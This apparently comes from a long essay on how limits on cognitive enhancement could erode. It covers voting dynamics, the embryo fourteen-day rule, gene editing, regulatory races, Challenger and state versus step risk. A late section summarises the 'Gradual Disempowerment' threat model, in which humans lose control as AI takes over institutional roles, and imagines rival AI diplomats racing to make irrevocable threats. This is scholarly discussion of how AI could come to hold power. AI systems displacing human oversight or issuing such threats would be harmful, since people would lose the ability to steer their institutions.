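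The slide in the table depends on voters who like the middle position least. Suppose instead that 30% want no clinics, 40% want them for patients only and 30% want them for everyone. Suppose also that both outer groups prefer the middle position to the opposite extreme. The middle group can then vote with the enthusiasts to build the clinics and with the objectors to keep healthy people out. The line holds as long as attitudes stay the same. It fails when enough people think that clinics are a waste of money but that, once the country has paid for them, they might as well be open to everyone.

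Two majority votes can even produce a result that almost nobody wants. Rizzo and Whitman show this in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* with an example about welfare and immigration, and the same figures can be applied to implants. Suppose 49% of voters want implants to be legal but would rather have no implants than let employers ask about them. Another 49% want no implants, but if implants are legal, they want employers to be able to ask about them. The remaining 2% want both changes. Legalisation passes with 51% of the vote, and the employers' right to ask then passes with a different 51%. Applicants now have to tell employers whether they have an implant, although 98% of voters would have preferred to have no implants at all.

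A first step may also change what people believe. Someone who knows little about an illegal drug can reasonably take the ban as a sign that it is dangerous, since legislators probably asked experts. Similarly, people may take a regulator's approval of an implant as a sign that such implants are safe and proper. Volokh expects this effect to be stronger where people have no firm views, trust the institutions involved and find the question complicated. Most people are roughly in this position on brain implants.

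People may misremember why a regulator approved a technology. A regulator might allow an implant because it treats dementia. Ten years later, people may recall only that the regulator approved a device for improving memory, and that reason applies to healthy people too. They may also misjudge the results. If ambitious people are the first to buy the implant and then earn more, their neighbours may credit the implant rather than their ambition.

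New users and manufacturers can shift political power. Suppose 80% of people with implants would vote to allow a stronger model, compared with 45% of everyone else. The stronger model would get about 47% of the vote if 5% of voters had implants, and 52% if 20% did. Manufacturers would also have money to spend on campaigns, and their employees' jobs would depend on sales.

Finally, each change may be too small to be worth a fight. If a law limits implants to 200 electrodes and someone proposes 210, most voters won't study the question. Journalists would rather report a first step than a seventh, and a politician who made a speech against ten electrodes would look eccentric. The people who care most about small changes are usually those who want them, so they tend to win, and they can then propose 220.

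Slippery slopes can also lead towards prohibition. If a country bans stimulants for healthy students but hardly enforces the ban, some voters who never wanted it may come to support drug tests before exams because they dislike seeing the law ignored. In Volokh's marijuana example, a strict ban initially gets only 50% of the vote, but a weak ban passes with 60%, and strict enforcement then passes with 60% too. Someone who bans a low level of enhancement to prevent a high one may therefore start a slide towards stricter prohibition, which she would also dislike.

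### Vague limits and precise ones

Committees and courts often decide a case by comparing it with earlier ones. Rizzo and Whitman describe how this can turn the sorites argument into a series of real decisions. If every request for an implant had a score, from 1 for the clearest case for approval to 0 for the clearest case for refusal, a committee might treat two cases as alike when their scores differed by less than 0.1. It would approve a stroke patient at 0.95, then a patient at 0.9 because she resembles him, then one at 0.85, and so on until it had approved a healthy student at 0.1. If it had begun by refusing the student, the same method would have led it to refuse the stroke patient, so the outcome depends on which case came first.

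Vague rules make this more likely, because a committee that can't tell what "necessary for health" means will look at its last decision. Some precise rules have a similar weakness. "No implant may raise memory above the level the patient was born to reach" is clear, but nobody can measure that level, so doctors would have to copy one another's guesses.

An exact number solves the problem for individual decisions, because the committee can count electrodes. But people may then argue about the number itself, one step at a time. If 200 electrodes are allowed, why not 201? Rizzo and Whitman warn that the rule's arbitrariness may itself weaken the resolve to keep it. Both those who drew the line and those who want to move it know it could just as well have been elsewhere.

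A rule's purpose can help settle unclear cases. A court applying "no vehicles in the park" to a motorised wheelchair can ask what the rule is for, and will probably decide that it is meant to protect people on foot from serious accidents. This works because almost everyone agrees about the purpose. People who want to limit enhancement, such as McKibben, Kass and Agar, have quite different reasons, so asking about the purpose of a limit may just reopen the argument.

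There is some experimental evidence that accepting one case widens a category. *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) reports a study in which 60 students were told about an imaginary dispute over which areas of Finland should have protected status. An area qualified if it had an unusually high number of large animal species. The students learned that areas with 114 and 149 species had failed and that areas with 224 and 259 had qualified. One group also learned that an area with 194 species had qualified, and another group learned the same about an area with 218. Both groups had to decide whether an area with 179 species qualified.

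In the first group, 11 of 15 people said that the area with 179 species qualified, while nobody in the second group did. The difference makes sense, because 179 is closer to 194 than to 149, but closer to 149 than to 218. Two other groups read a warning that protecting an area with more species, 194 for one group and 218 for the other, would lead to protection for the area with 179. People found the warning more convincing when the figure was 194, rating it 4 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.6 when it was 218.

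In further experiments, the same researchers found that people consider a slope argument stronger when its steps seem more probable, and when its beginning and end are similar enough to belong in one category (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011, *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*). The evidence is still thin. Anderson (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, counts only a few lines of research on the psychology of these arguments. The students in 2006 also had no stake in Finnish land and made a single decision, whereas people who think implants are wrong may not be so easily led by an example. But the result suggests that a limit is safer if there is a wide gap between the cases people accept and the cases they want to exclude, because an accepted case just inside the limit makes the next one look normal.

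### The need for evidence

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, would tell opponents of enhancement to stop using causal slope arguments. He asks how anyone knows that an acceptable first step will lead to a bad last one. A counsellor who tells an alcoholic not to have one drink at a party can point to what happened the last few times he did. Her advice is good because of that history, and calling it a slippery slope adds nothing. Without the history, the advice would be too cautious, because many people drink without becoming alcoholics.

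He also thinks these arguments mostly protect the status quo. Defenders of slavery and segregation used them, warning that small concessions would end with black governors and interracial marriage. Their forecast was partly right, since small changes did lead to larger ones, but they were wrong to think the larger ones were bad. Volokh describes a similar case from Vermont, where the state's highest court ruled that same-sex couples must have most of the legal benefits of marriage. The court relied partly on earlier laws that allowed gay adoption and punished hate crimes. Critics had dismissed the idea that a hate crime law could help lead to such a ruling as "arrant nonsense", but it did, and many people are glad.

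An opponent of enhancement could therefore correctly predict what a memory implant will lead to and still be wrong to object to it. LaFollette adds that people form habits by refusing as well as by acting, so they can't avoid slippery slopes by keeping things as they are. A society that rejects every new implant may become worse at judging which ones to accept.

LaFollette's demand for evidence is fair, and Volokh's mechanisms partly meet it by telling people what to look for, such as how many voters object to implants only because of their price, or whether manufacturers are paying for a campaign. But Volokh invented his vote shares, so they show only that a slide is possible, not that it is likely. *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* goes further than LaFollette and argues that people should not use these arguments at all. Slippery slope arguments rely on people being bad at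 keeping to distinctions, and such people are presumably also bad at telling good slope arguments from bad ones. But this is a slippery slope argument too, so anyone it convinces has a reason to distrust it. Looking at limits that people have actually drawn is more useful.

### Fourteen days

The limit on laboratory research with human embryos is the one most like an arbitrary point on a continuous scale. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing this research, but only for the first fourteen days after fertilisation. The committee accepted that development is continuous and that no stage matters more than all the others, but it wanted a precise limit to reassure the public.

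The choice of fourteen days had some basis in biology. The primitive streak appears around that time, and Origo's *Brit tudósok lazítani akarnak az embrió kíséltetekre vonatkozó törvényen* (2023) describes it as the structure that marks the beginning of the brain and spinal cord. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people doubt that it is already one individual. But the streak forms gradually, and these reasons would have supported a limit of thirteen or fifteen days about as well.

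Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990. A few years earlier, many members had supported a bill that would have banned almost all embryo research. Volokh's theory could explain the change. He argues that people may reject a policy they like because they fear what will follow, and that a firm barrier further along can make them willing to accept it. A member who could tolerate research on a week-old embryo but not on a two-month-old one had good reason to vote for a law that allowed the first and banned the second.

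Other countries also adopted the fourteen-day rule. Origo lists the United States, Japan, China and the Netherlands among those where it guides research, while Germany and Russia allow no embryo research. For a long time hardly anyone could have crossed this arbitrary line, so its apparent success was weak evidence that such lines hold. In the 1980s scientists could keep human embryos alive for only about a week. In 2016, 32 years after Warnock's report, teams in Britain and the United States kept some alive for twelve or thirteen days and ended the experiments because of the rule. They were the first who had to give up an experiment for it.

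The limit began to weaken five years later, in 2021, when the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing embryos past fourteen days from its list of prohibited activities. It set no new limit and left such experiments to case-by-case review where national law permits them. Rizzo and Whitman would presumably expect further loosening, because reviewers without a fixed limit have to compare each proposal with the last one.

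Scientists have good reasons to want a longer period. According to Origo, they know little about development between the second and fifth weeks, and studying it could help them understand miscarriages and conditions such as spina bifida. In the project behind Origo's report, 70 people in Britain spent fifteen hours on the question, talking to scientists, ethicists and people with personal experience of fertility treatment. Most then supported extending or otherwise changing the limit, provided there was strict regulation. They also worried that a change might lead to genetically engineered people.

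In November 2024 Britain's fertility regulator backed a new limit of 28 days. Supporters point out that scientists can study later stages using tissue from terminated pregnancies, so they have less need for lab-grown embryos. This reason is sensible, but it makes the limit depend partly on what researchers need, whereas Warnock's limit depended on what an embryo is at fourteen days. The same kind of reason would support a 35-day limit if better methods made it useful to grow embryos for that long.

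Reform has still been slow. Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation* reports that on 4 June 2026 the Lords debated whether the law on fertility treatment was still adequate, and speakers were still discussing what to change in the 1990 Act. The scientists' society only had to revise a document, but a British government has to find time in Parliament, persuade members with strong religious or moral objections, and take responsibility for the result. The delay keeps the fourteen-day limit in place even when the reasons for it no longer convince the experts.

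Scientists may also get around the limit without moving it. They can grow stem cells into structures that resemble early embryos, without an egg or sperm, and it isn't clear that a rule about embryos covers them. The 70 participants wanted rules for these structures too. A limit on implants could fail in the same way if engineers achieved the same effect with a headset.

### Editing embryos and choosing among them

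Bans on heritable gene editing draw the line roughly where McKibben wanted it, and checking whether a laboratory has crossed it doesn't require counting days. Many countries have such bans. A 1997 Council of Europe treaty prohibits heritable editing in the states that have joined, British law bans it, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials.

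In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. He had shown that one determined person could cross the line, but there was no rush to follow him. Other laboratories had the tools, so the reaction probably helped deter them. They also had little to gain, because the edits were unreliable and most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can avoid it by choosing an unaffected embryo.

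Companies now want to make editing safer. In 2025 the American start-ups Manhattan Genomics and Preventive announced that they would work on correcting disease genes in embryos. Preventive said it had raised about $30 million and would first study whether the method could be safe. That year, several scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. If the research goes well, the ban will lose its best practical support, because people who obeyed it mainly for safety will no longer have that reason. Investors will also want a market for the product. These are two of Volokh's mechanisms, lower costs and a new interest group.

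Britain has already made one exception. Some women have faulty DNA in their mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, and can pass severe diseases to their children. In 2015 Parliament allowed doctors to combine the parents' main DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg, and in July 2025 a team in Newcastle reported eight births. A daughter born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so the change is heritable. Opponents had warned that it would lead to designer babies, but the ban on editing the main DNA was still in place ten years later. This is modest evidence that people can move a line once, for a specific purpose, and then hold it.

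Choosing among embryos has moved much further, from avoiding diseases a child would certainly have to avoiding risks an adult might face. In 1990 doctors in London used embryo testing to help couples avoid diseases that mainly affect boys. Testing then spread to many conditions caused by a single gene. In 2006 Britain's regulator decided to consider tests for genes that make breast or bowel cancer likely later in life, even though some carriers never become ill.

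In the United States, companies went on to offer parents scores for their embryos' risk of common diseases, calculated by adding up the small effects of thousands of genes. By 2025 some, including Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were also offering predictions of intelligence. These predictions are weak, and embryos from the same couple usually differ only slightly, but parents can now choose an embryo for a trait unrelated to disease.

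Further testing takes little extra work, which explains much of this. A clinic that has already taken cells from an embryo to look for one disease can get more information from the same sample. The parents don't need another operation, and the company needs only a better statistical model. The United States also had no clear national line, whereas the British regulator decides which conditions clinics may test for. Its list has grown a lot but still includes only diseases. The comparison suggests that putting someone in charge of a line matters more than finding the perfect place for it. Even so, a British couple who obtained their embryos' genetic data could send it to a company abroad.

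### Soldiers and poison gas

France tried to draw a line on augmenting soldiers before it had anything to forbid. In December 2020 the defence ministry's ethics committee published an opinion that allowed research on augmentation, including implants, but opposed genetic changes and any changes that would take away a soldier's free will or make it hard to return to civilian life. The defence minister, Florence Parly, said France would say yes to Iron Man's armour and no to Spider-Man's mutations.

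The superhero version is easier to apply than the committee's. Anyone can see whether a soldier has put on armour, but people will disagree about how much an implant for staying calm under fire affects his free will. The genetic part of the opinion is clearer and will probably last longer. Parly also said the position could change with circumstances. That is reasonable for a new technology, but a rival could infer from it that pressure might work. No rival has yet tested the opinion by sending soldiers with brain implants into battle.

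Military limits can hold even in a desperate war. Germany and the Western Allies both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but didn't use it against each other on the battlefield. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that "no gas" is a simple rule that two enemies can both recognise without negotiating, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. An army that fired a few gas shells at a fortress might think it was keeping to a moderate limit, while its enemy thought there was no longer any limit.

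"No edited embryos" is like Schelling's "no gas", and Agar's rule of "only moderate enhancement" is like "some gas". Agar's rule might be wiser than a complete ban and still be worse at coordinating people who don't trust each other. The fourteen-day limit on embryo research is an awkward case for Schelling's point, because it allows some research and forbids more. But that limit had other support. Governments wrote it into law or guidelines, and scientists had talked openly with one another for years, which armies at war can't do.

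Enemies also had other reasons to follow Schelling's rule. Gas was hard to aim, the wind could blow it back, and each side expected the other to retaliate. But Japan used gas in China, which couldn't reply in kind, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. A simple rule helped enemies restrain themselves when both had reasons to, but it did little to protect those who couldn't punish a breach.

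### Conditions that help a line last

The limits that lasted were easy to see. A shell either contains gas or doesn't, and a laboratory has a record of the day it fertilised an egg. A clear line also protects against small changes, because people notice the first breach. The Finnish experiment is consistent with this. If no edited embryo is acceptable, there is no accepted case just inside the line that a new one could resemble.

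For most of the time, people also had little reason to cross these lines. Scientists couldn't grow embryos to fourteen days, couples rarely needed editing, and gas offered armies little that explosives didn't. When crossing the line became attractive, as it did for embryo researchers after 2016, pressure to move it followed within a few years. So a long record of obedience is weak evidence that a limit will hold once people want to cross it.

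Enforcement has offset some of the temptation to cross these lines. British scientists need a licence for human embryo research and risk prosecution if they break the rules, and He Jiankui went to prison. In sport, officials have kept the ban on doping for decades even though many athletes break it. A line can survive as a rule that people still recognise and sometimes enforce. That may be enough to slow a practice down, but it wouldn't reassure a lawyer who loses clients to a colleague with a secret implant.

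A limit is also more likely to hold if only a few parties have to keep it. Suppose each has a 1% chance of breaking it in any given year. With two parties, the chance that neither breaks it in thirty years is about 55% (0.99^60). With ten, the chance that none does is about 5% (0.99^300). If millions of people have to respect a line, some will breach it, so it can last only if one breach doesn't lead to many more. Laboratories that can edit embryos are much easier to watch than parents who want a score for a predicted trait.

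These cases are a poor sample, however, because they are well known only where a line lasted surprisingly long or someone broke it spectacularly. Many other lines have probably disappeared without anyone writing about them, such as the objection most Americans once had to IVF. Limits that no one wanted to cross are also easy to miss, since there is nothing to report. A fair test would start with a list of limits that people proposed in, say, 1970 and check what became of each.

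The sample also leaves out the situation that matters most for the middle of the slider, where adults buy enhancements for themselves to keep up at work. Millions of people would be involved, and the temptation would be strong. The line might also be hard to see. Surgeons could give a woman with a brain injury an implant that restores her memory to its old level. If the manufacturer later sent a software update that improved her memory further, she would go from treatment to enhancement without a new operation that anyone could forbid.

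## The same pattern in races to the bottom and drift into danger

In that example, no rival forces the patient to accept the update, and nobody decides that she should be enhanced. People lost limits in similar ways long before brain implants. In a race to the bottom, each party relaxes its rules for fear of losing out to others that have relaxed theirs. Drift happens when people move into danger through changes that are each too small to alarm anyone. Lawyers, economists and sociologists have studied real cases of both, and the slider resembles some of them more than others.

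### Competing to have the weakest law

In the 1920s and 1930s several American states tried to protect independent shopkeepers from national chains by taxing a chain more heavily the more shops it had. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Florida's tax by six votes to three in *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee* (1933). Louis Brandeis, one of the three dissenters, explained in *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (1933) how American companies had been able to grow so large.

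Most states once limited how much capital a company could hold and what business it could do, because people feared corporate power. Then New Jersey and a few other states dropped their limits to earn fees from companies that registered there, which began what Brandeis called a race "not of diligence but of laxity". A company could register in New Jersey and trade in New York, so New York's limits no longer protected New Yorkers, and keeping them only cost the state fees.

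One state could do little about this alone. In 1913 New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, got the legislature to tighten the law, and companies began to register in Delaware instead. About two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are now registered there.

New York was in a worse position than the lawyer whose rival got an implant. If she refused one, she would lose clients but keep her sleep, whereas New York's limits achieved almost nothing once New Jersey had dropped its own. A ban on embryo editing meant to keep children's chances roughly equal could fail in the same way if rich parents can go abroad for the procedure.

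Lawyers still disagree about whether the race between states over company law produced bad law. William Cary revived the complaint in 1974, accusing Delaware of favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose managers could legally cheat them, so managers who needed money had a reason to choose a state with good law. The disagreement is mostly about whether those who choose the rules also bear the consequences. An adult who buys an implant bears most of the risk to her health, which should encourage clinics to compete on safety. But her getting ahead harms her rivals, and when parents choose for a child, the child suffers from their mistakes.

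Races of this kind seem to be less common than Brandeis's account suggests. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveyed research on labour law, environmental protection, company law and banking. A race can happen only if companies move to wherever the rules suit them and governments set their rules with those moves in mind. The survey found that both conditions rarely hold. More often, politics within each state or country produces a patchwork of rules. When rules do converge, it is usually because governments have copied one another or agreed on a common standard.

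Environmental law is a disputed case. Since the 1970s the US government has set minimum environmental standards for states. Richard Revesz argued in 1992 that such minimums may not prevent harmful competition even where it exists, because a state that can't offer factories weaker pollution rules can offer them lower taxes. Peter Swire answered critics of the race-to-the-bottom theory by predicting failures if the government repealed the minimums. It hasn't, so his prediction is untested. Revesz's point applies to enhancement too. If a country banned memory implants, office workers might compete by working longer hours instead.

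Competition can also push rivals toward the middle. *The Race to the Middle* (2025) argues that American states often converge on mainstream rules, partly because companies want rules they already know and partly because rules are more useful when they work with those of other states. Ordinary laws are also less likely to provoke federal intervention. Enhancement could converge in a similar way. If most offices used software made for one common implant, someone with a much stronger but incompatible model might lose more than she gained.

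### When competition makes rules stricter

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called the opposite of a race to the bottom the "California effect." Because of California's smog, Congress let the state set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers didn't want to lose such a large market, and building one clean version of a car was often cheaper than building two. Congress later let other states adopt California's limits, and several did. Carmakers that had already paid for cleaner engines had less reason to oppose this, and some reason to want their competitors to face the same rule.

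California could keep dirty cars out of its market, but a company chartered under Delaware's lax rules could sell its goods in any state. Standards therefore tend to rise when a large market can refuse what it objects to and making one version costs less than making several. They are more likely to fall when people can get around the rule and still sell to the same customers.

Implant safety rules meet Vogel's conditions fairly well. The European Union can keep a dangerous implant off its market, and few manufacturers would want separate production lines for safe and unsafe models. A limit on how far an implant may improve memory is harder to spread, because the manufacturer could sell the same device everywhere and change one software setting. And a country that forbids the stronger setting still has to compete with foreigners who use it. Customs officers can't tell by inspecting a foreign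 motor whether an implant helped the engineer design it.

Sports organisers are more like California, because they can test athletes and exclude those who fail. Universities and professional bodies could try to do the same, though testing applicants for edited genes is much more intrusive than measuring a car's exhaust.

Enhancement also meets the conditions set by Carruthers and Lamoreaux more easily than most industries do, because a patient can fly out for an operation and come home enhanced, while a factory has to stay where the rules are lax. Some places compete for such visitors. In Próspera, a privately run zone in Honduras that advertises its light regulation, foreigners have been able to buy a muscle-building gene therapy that American regulators haven't approved. So it is reasonable to worry about a race to the bottom in how much enhancement governments permit, but less so in how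 safe the products will be.

### Small decisions that nobody adds up

People can also lose something they value without any rivalry. The economist Alfred Kahn gave an example in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). The railway was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, in New York State, in all weather. But on most days travellers preferred cars, buses and planes, and the railway eventually ended its passenger service because it earned too little. Each traveller had made a sensible choice about a single trip, but nobody had asked the town's residents whether they wanted to keep the railway.

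Suppose 10,000 residents would each pay $30 a year to know that a train will run in a snowstorm, and the line needs $200,000 a year on top of its ticket sales. Together the residents value the service at $300,000 a year, so the line is worth keeping. But the railway can charge only the people who board, so the line closes. The ecologist William Odum later used Kahn's idea to explain why almost half the coastal marshland in Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970. Hundreds of owners had each put a small plot to some other use, though no one had planned the overall loss.

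On the slider, ordinary careers for people without implants might disappear. Each buyer decides only about her own memory, but as implants spread, employers redesign one job after another for people who have them, until people without them can hardly find work. Many buyers might have voted to keep those careers available if someone had asked them. Weak transhumanists suggest that each generation vote on whether to take the next step, but this wouldn't solve the problem, because each vote would be another small decision. Voters would have to consider where the whole series of steps was leading.

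### Working closer to the edge

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar process inside organisations in a 1997 paper. In his model, an organisation works within three limits. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and an accident becomes likely if it crosses the third. Managers avoid bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff avoid overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both habits tend to move the organisation towards an accident. Managers and staff soon notice if money is short or people are exhausted, but they may not notice that safety has declined until something goes wrong.

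Backup safeguards can hide how close a system is to an accident. Skipping one of two safeguards has no visible effect while the other works, so a crew can come to treat skipping it as normal. Another crew may already be doing the same with the other safeguard. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen pointed out that the people responsible for the ship's design, cargo and timetable had made separate decisions and could not see how they would combine.

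He doubted that a wider safety margin would help for long, because people under pressure tend to use it up. A limit set a little below a person's threshold has the same problem, because an employer who wanted more from her would see the gap as room to ask for it. He recommended making the edge of safe operation visible and letting people practise recognising it.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, shows how a safety margin can disappear even while people study it carefully. The book is about the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had expected that hot gas would never damage the rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, calculated that a ring could survive worse damage, and classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights brought more damage, they judged it partly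 by what they had already accepted.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching Challenger the next morning, because they thought the cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed their joints. They couldn't prove it, and their managers overruled them. A joint failed and all seven astronauts died. Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of such risks the normalisation of deviance. She found that most of those involved had followed the rules, so nobody had noticed a moment when the programme became reckless.

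Past success had also reassured people. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. But if every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 flights in a row would still succeed about 38% of the time (0.96^24).

Doctors who fit implants could make the same mistake. Suppose the first users of a memory implant lose a little interest in their old friends, and their doctors decide the loss is tolerable. The users of the next model lose slightly more interest, but they seem normal compared with the first users. It would be safer to compare every new group with people who have no implant.

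Vaughan's account is less useful for predicting which anomalies will turn out to be dangerous. Organisations accept many that never hurt anyone, and sociologists rarely write about those. The Challenger disaster at least made the danger obvious. NASA stopped flying shuttles for more than two years and redesigned the joint, although it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after years of tolerating damage from falling foam. Someone moving up the slider might never get such a clear warning, because no accident occurs when a person stops caring about something she used to value.

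### Safe steps into a dangerous state

A series of steps can be dangerous even if every step is safe. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of risk. *State risk* comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates as long as the condition lasts. For instance, a large asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. *Step risk* comes from moving into a new condition, and it doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes.

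Suppose each step up the slider introduces a new implant model, and each launch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The total risk from all hundred launches is about 1%. Suppose each step also makes people slightly more dependent on a shared network, which adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a disastrous attack. At setting 100, the chance of an attack is 1% per year, or about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99^100).

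A regulator who checks only the launch will see a risk of 1 in 10,000 and approve it. But the extra dependence the launch creates carries a risk of about 1 in 100 over the following century, a hundred times the risk of the launch itself.

Drawing a line only partly solves this problem. At setting 50 the yearly chance is 0.5%, which adds up to about 39% over a century. A society could keep to its limit and still be in serious danger, because the risk builds up for as long as it stays there. Long pauses between steps also add danger, since people remain exposed to the risk they have already taken on. To lower that risk, they would have to make the network safer or depend on it less.

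Enhancement could also reduce state risk if, as Bostrom and Ord suggest, cleverer people were better at preventing pandemics. How fast to go depends on which risks are larger. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the state risks before advanced AI low compared with the step risk of creating it. This is a large part of why he doesn't want computer hardware to improve faster. The same reasoning would favour a slow approach to enhancement if the main danger was the operations, but less so if it was a long period of dependence.

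### Handing functions to AI a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) combines competition and drift in an argument about artificial intelligence. In its scenario, AI systems improve steadily and never plan to seize power, but people lose control anyway because companies, governments and audiences replace them with AI in one role after another.

Institutions serve people partly because people can steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions also do so because they need human work, which is easy to miss because they have always needed it. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century. A government funded by workers' taxes has a reason to educate them, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse an order. Governments funded by oil revenue depend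 less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

If AI did most of the work, this reason to look after people would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push work from people to AI. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that let AI decide faster, and countries would face similar pressure. Young people might also stop training for jobs that they expected AI to take over, which would make replacing human workers even more attractive.

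One institution might not be able to protect people from another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their wages. Those people then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps. The more wealth a limit costs, the more people gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt the limit, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have lost the most influence.

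The process might begin with something close to the slider. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later against AI alone. If those teams outperform unaided people but their output reflects human values less well, important work could move away from those values while a person is still involved in all of it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that people could lose their wages without losing their wealth. Humans own the companies and machines, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. The post accepts that most people might lose power this way, but expects it to pass to a small group of owners and officials, who would have good AI advice and be few enough to make a deal.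 The post considers it much less likely that every human would lose power, as long as AI systems are aligned (roughly, that they do what people want).

One reply is that formal ownership may not bring control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but he has little say in how the government spends it. But the comparison only partly helps the case for drift, because English kings noticed they were losing power and fought to keep it. Parliament's side executed one in 1649, and another fled the country in 1688.

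In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complains that people often answer a worry about one institution by relying on another, for instance by saying the state will redistribute the money. They still have to explain why the state would keep doing this once it no longer needed its citizens. A small group of leaders might also fail to agree, even with excellent advice. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of the paper imagines countries in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to make the first irrevocable threat. The co-author isn't sure whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. This uncertainty also matters for the slider, because cognitive enhancement would improve the negotiators on every side.

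*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests leaving much of the problem for later, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. This is an advantage over a sudden disaster, but the shuttle engineers had more than four years to respond to the damaged rings. People must also still be able to respond. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which people's abilities decline as they delegate more, making it ever harder for them to resist. The post also questions how well institutions serve people now. If they serve people badly, citizens have less to lose, but they may also be less able to correct the course.

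A legal study, *How to Count AIs* (2026), gives a more confident answer, at least for the kinds of disempowerment that call for a political remedy, because people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That power is a good reason to act while governments still need their citizens. It is less reassuring in the longer term, because Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue even if they decide less and less.

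Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He points out that the scenarios include feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods, and in 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more conflict of this kind, and he expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths.

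He is probably right that a smooth decline is unlikely. A step that is small for a company may be large for a worker who loses her job, and she and her colleagues may resist it together. But as Jedlička acknowledges, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance can change how fast a technology spreads and who benefits without necessarily changing where it leads. Unenhanced workers could also organise against implants, and their chances would probably be best while they were still a majority.

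### The cases side by side

| Case | What moves | Who moves it | What each step gains | Who could stop it | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual enhancement | People's setting on the slider | Patients, parents, employers and armies | Better abilities, and sometimes a lead over rivals | National regulators for a time, or countries acting together | Often for devices, but much less for edited genes or changed values |
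| American company law | Limits on companies | State legislatures | Registration fees | Congress | Yes, by passing a federal law |
| Ithaca's railway | Passenger service | Travellers, one trip at a time | A more convenient trip | A town or state willing to pay for the line | Yes, at a high cost |
| Rasmussen's organisations | Distance from an accident | Managers and staff | Lower costs or less work | Managers or inspectors who can see the edge | Yes, until there is an accident |
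| Shuttle O-rings | The damage that engineers accept | Engineers and managers | A launch on schedule | NASA's managers | The design, yes, but not the deaths |
| Gradual disempowerment | The share of work and decisions left to AI | Companies, governments and consumers | Speed and lower costs | Governments acting together while people still have influence | Disputed |

Legislators, travellers and engineers stayed much the same while their circumstances changed. People in Ithaca could still regret losing the train, and Congress could still understand why states had once limited companies. Moving the slider, however, changes the people who would have to reverse the process. Gradual disempowerment lies in between, since AI may alter people's skills and tastes without changing their bodies.

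The comparison with AI is also limited in an important way, because an economy run by AI may no longer need people, while an economy of enhanced workers would still need those workers, and its institutions would have a reason to look after them. Enhanced workers might therefore keep their influence all the way up the slider, while people without enhancements lost theirs. If so, gradual enhancement is more likely to divide people by whether institutions need them than to disempower everyone.

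*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the disempowerment of surviving humans as permanent only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Enhancement could be judged in a similar way, by whether people could still go back down the slider and whether anyone would still want to. Removable implants and unmodified copies of software would help people go back. Preserving the desire to go back is harder, but a society would have a better chance if some of its members had stayed at a low setting and the others still listened to them.
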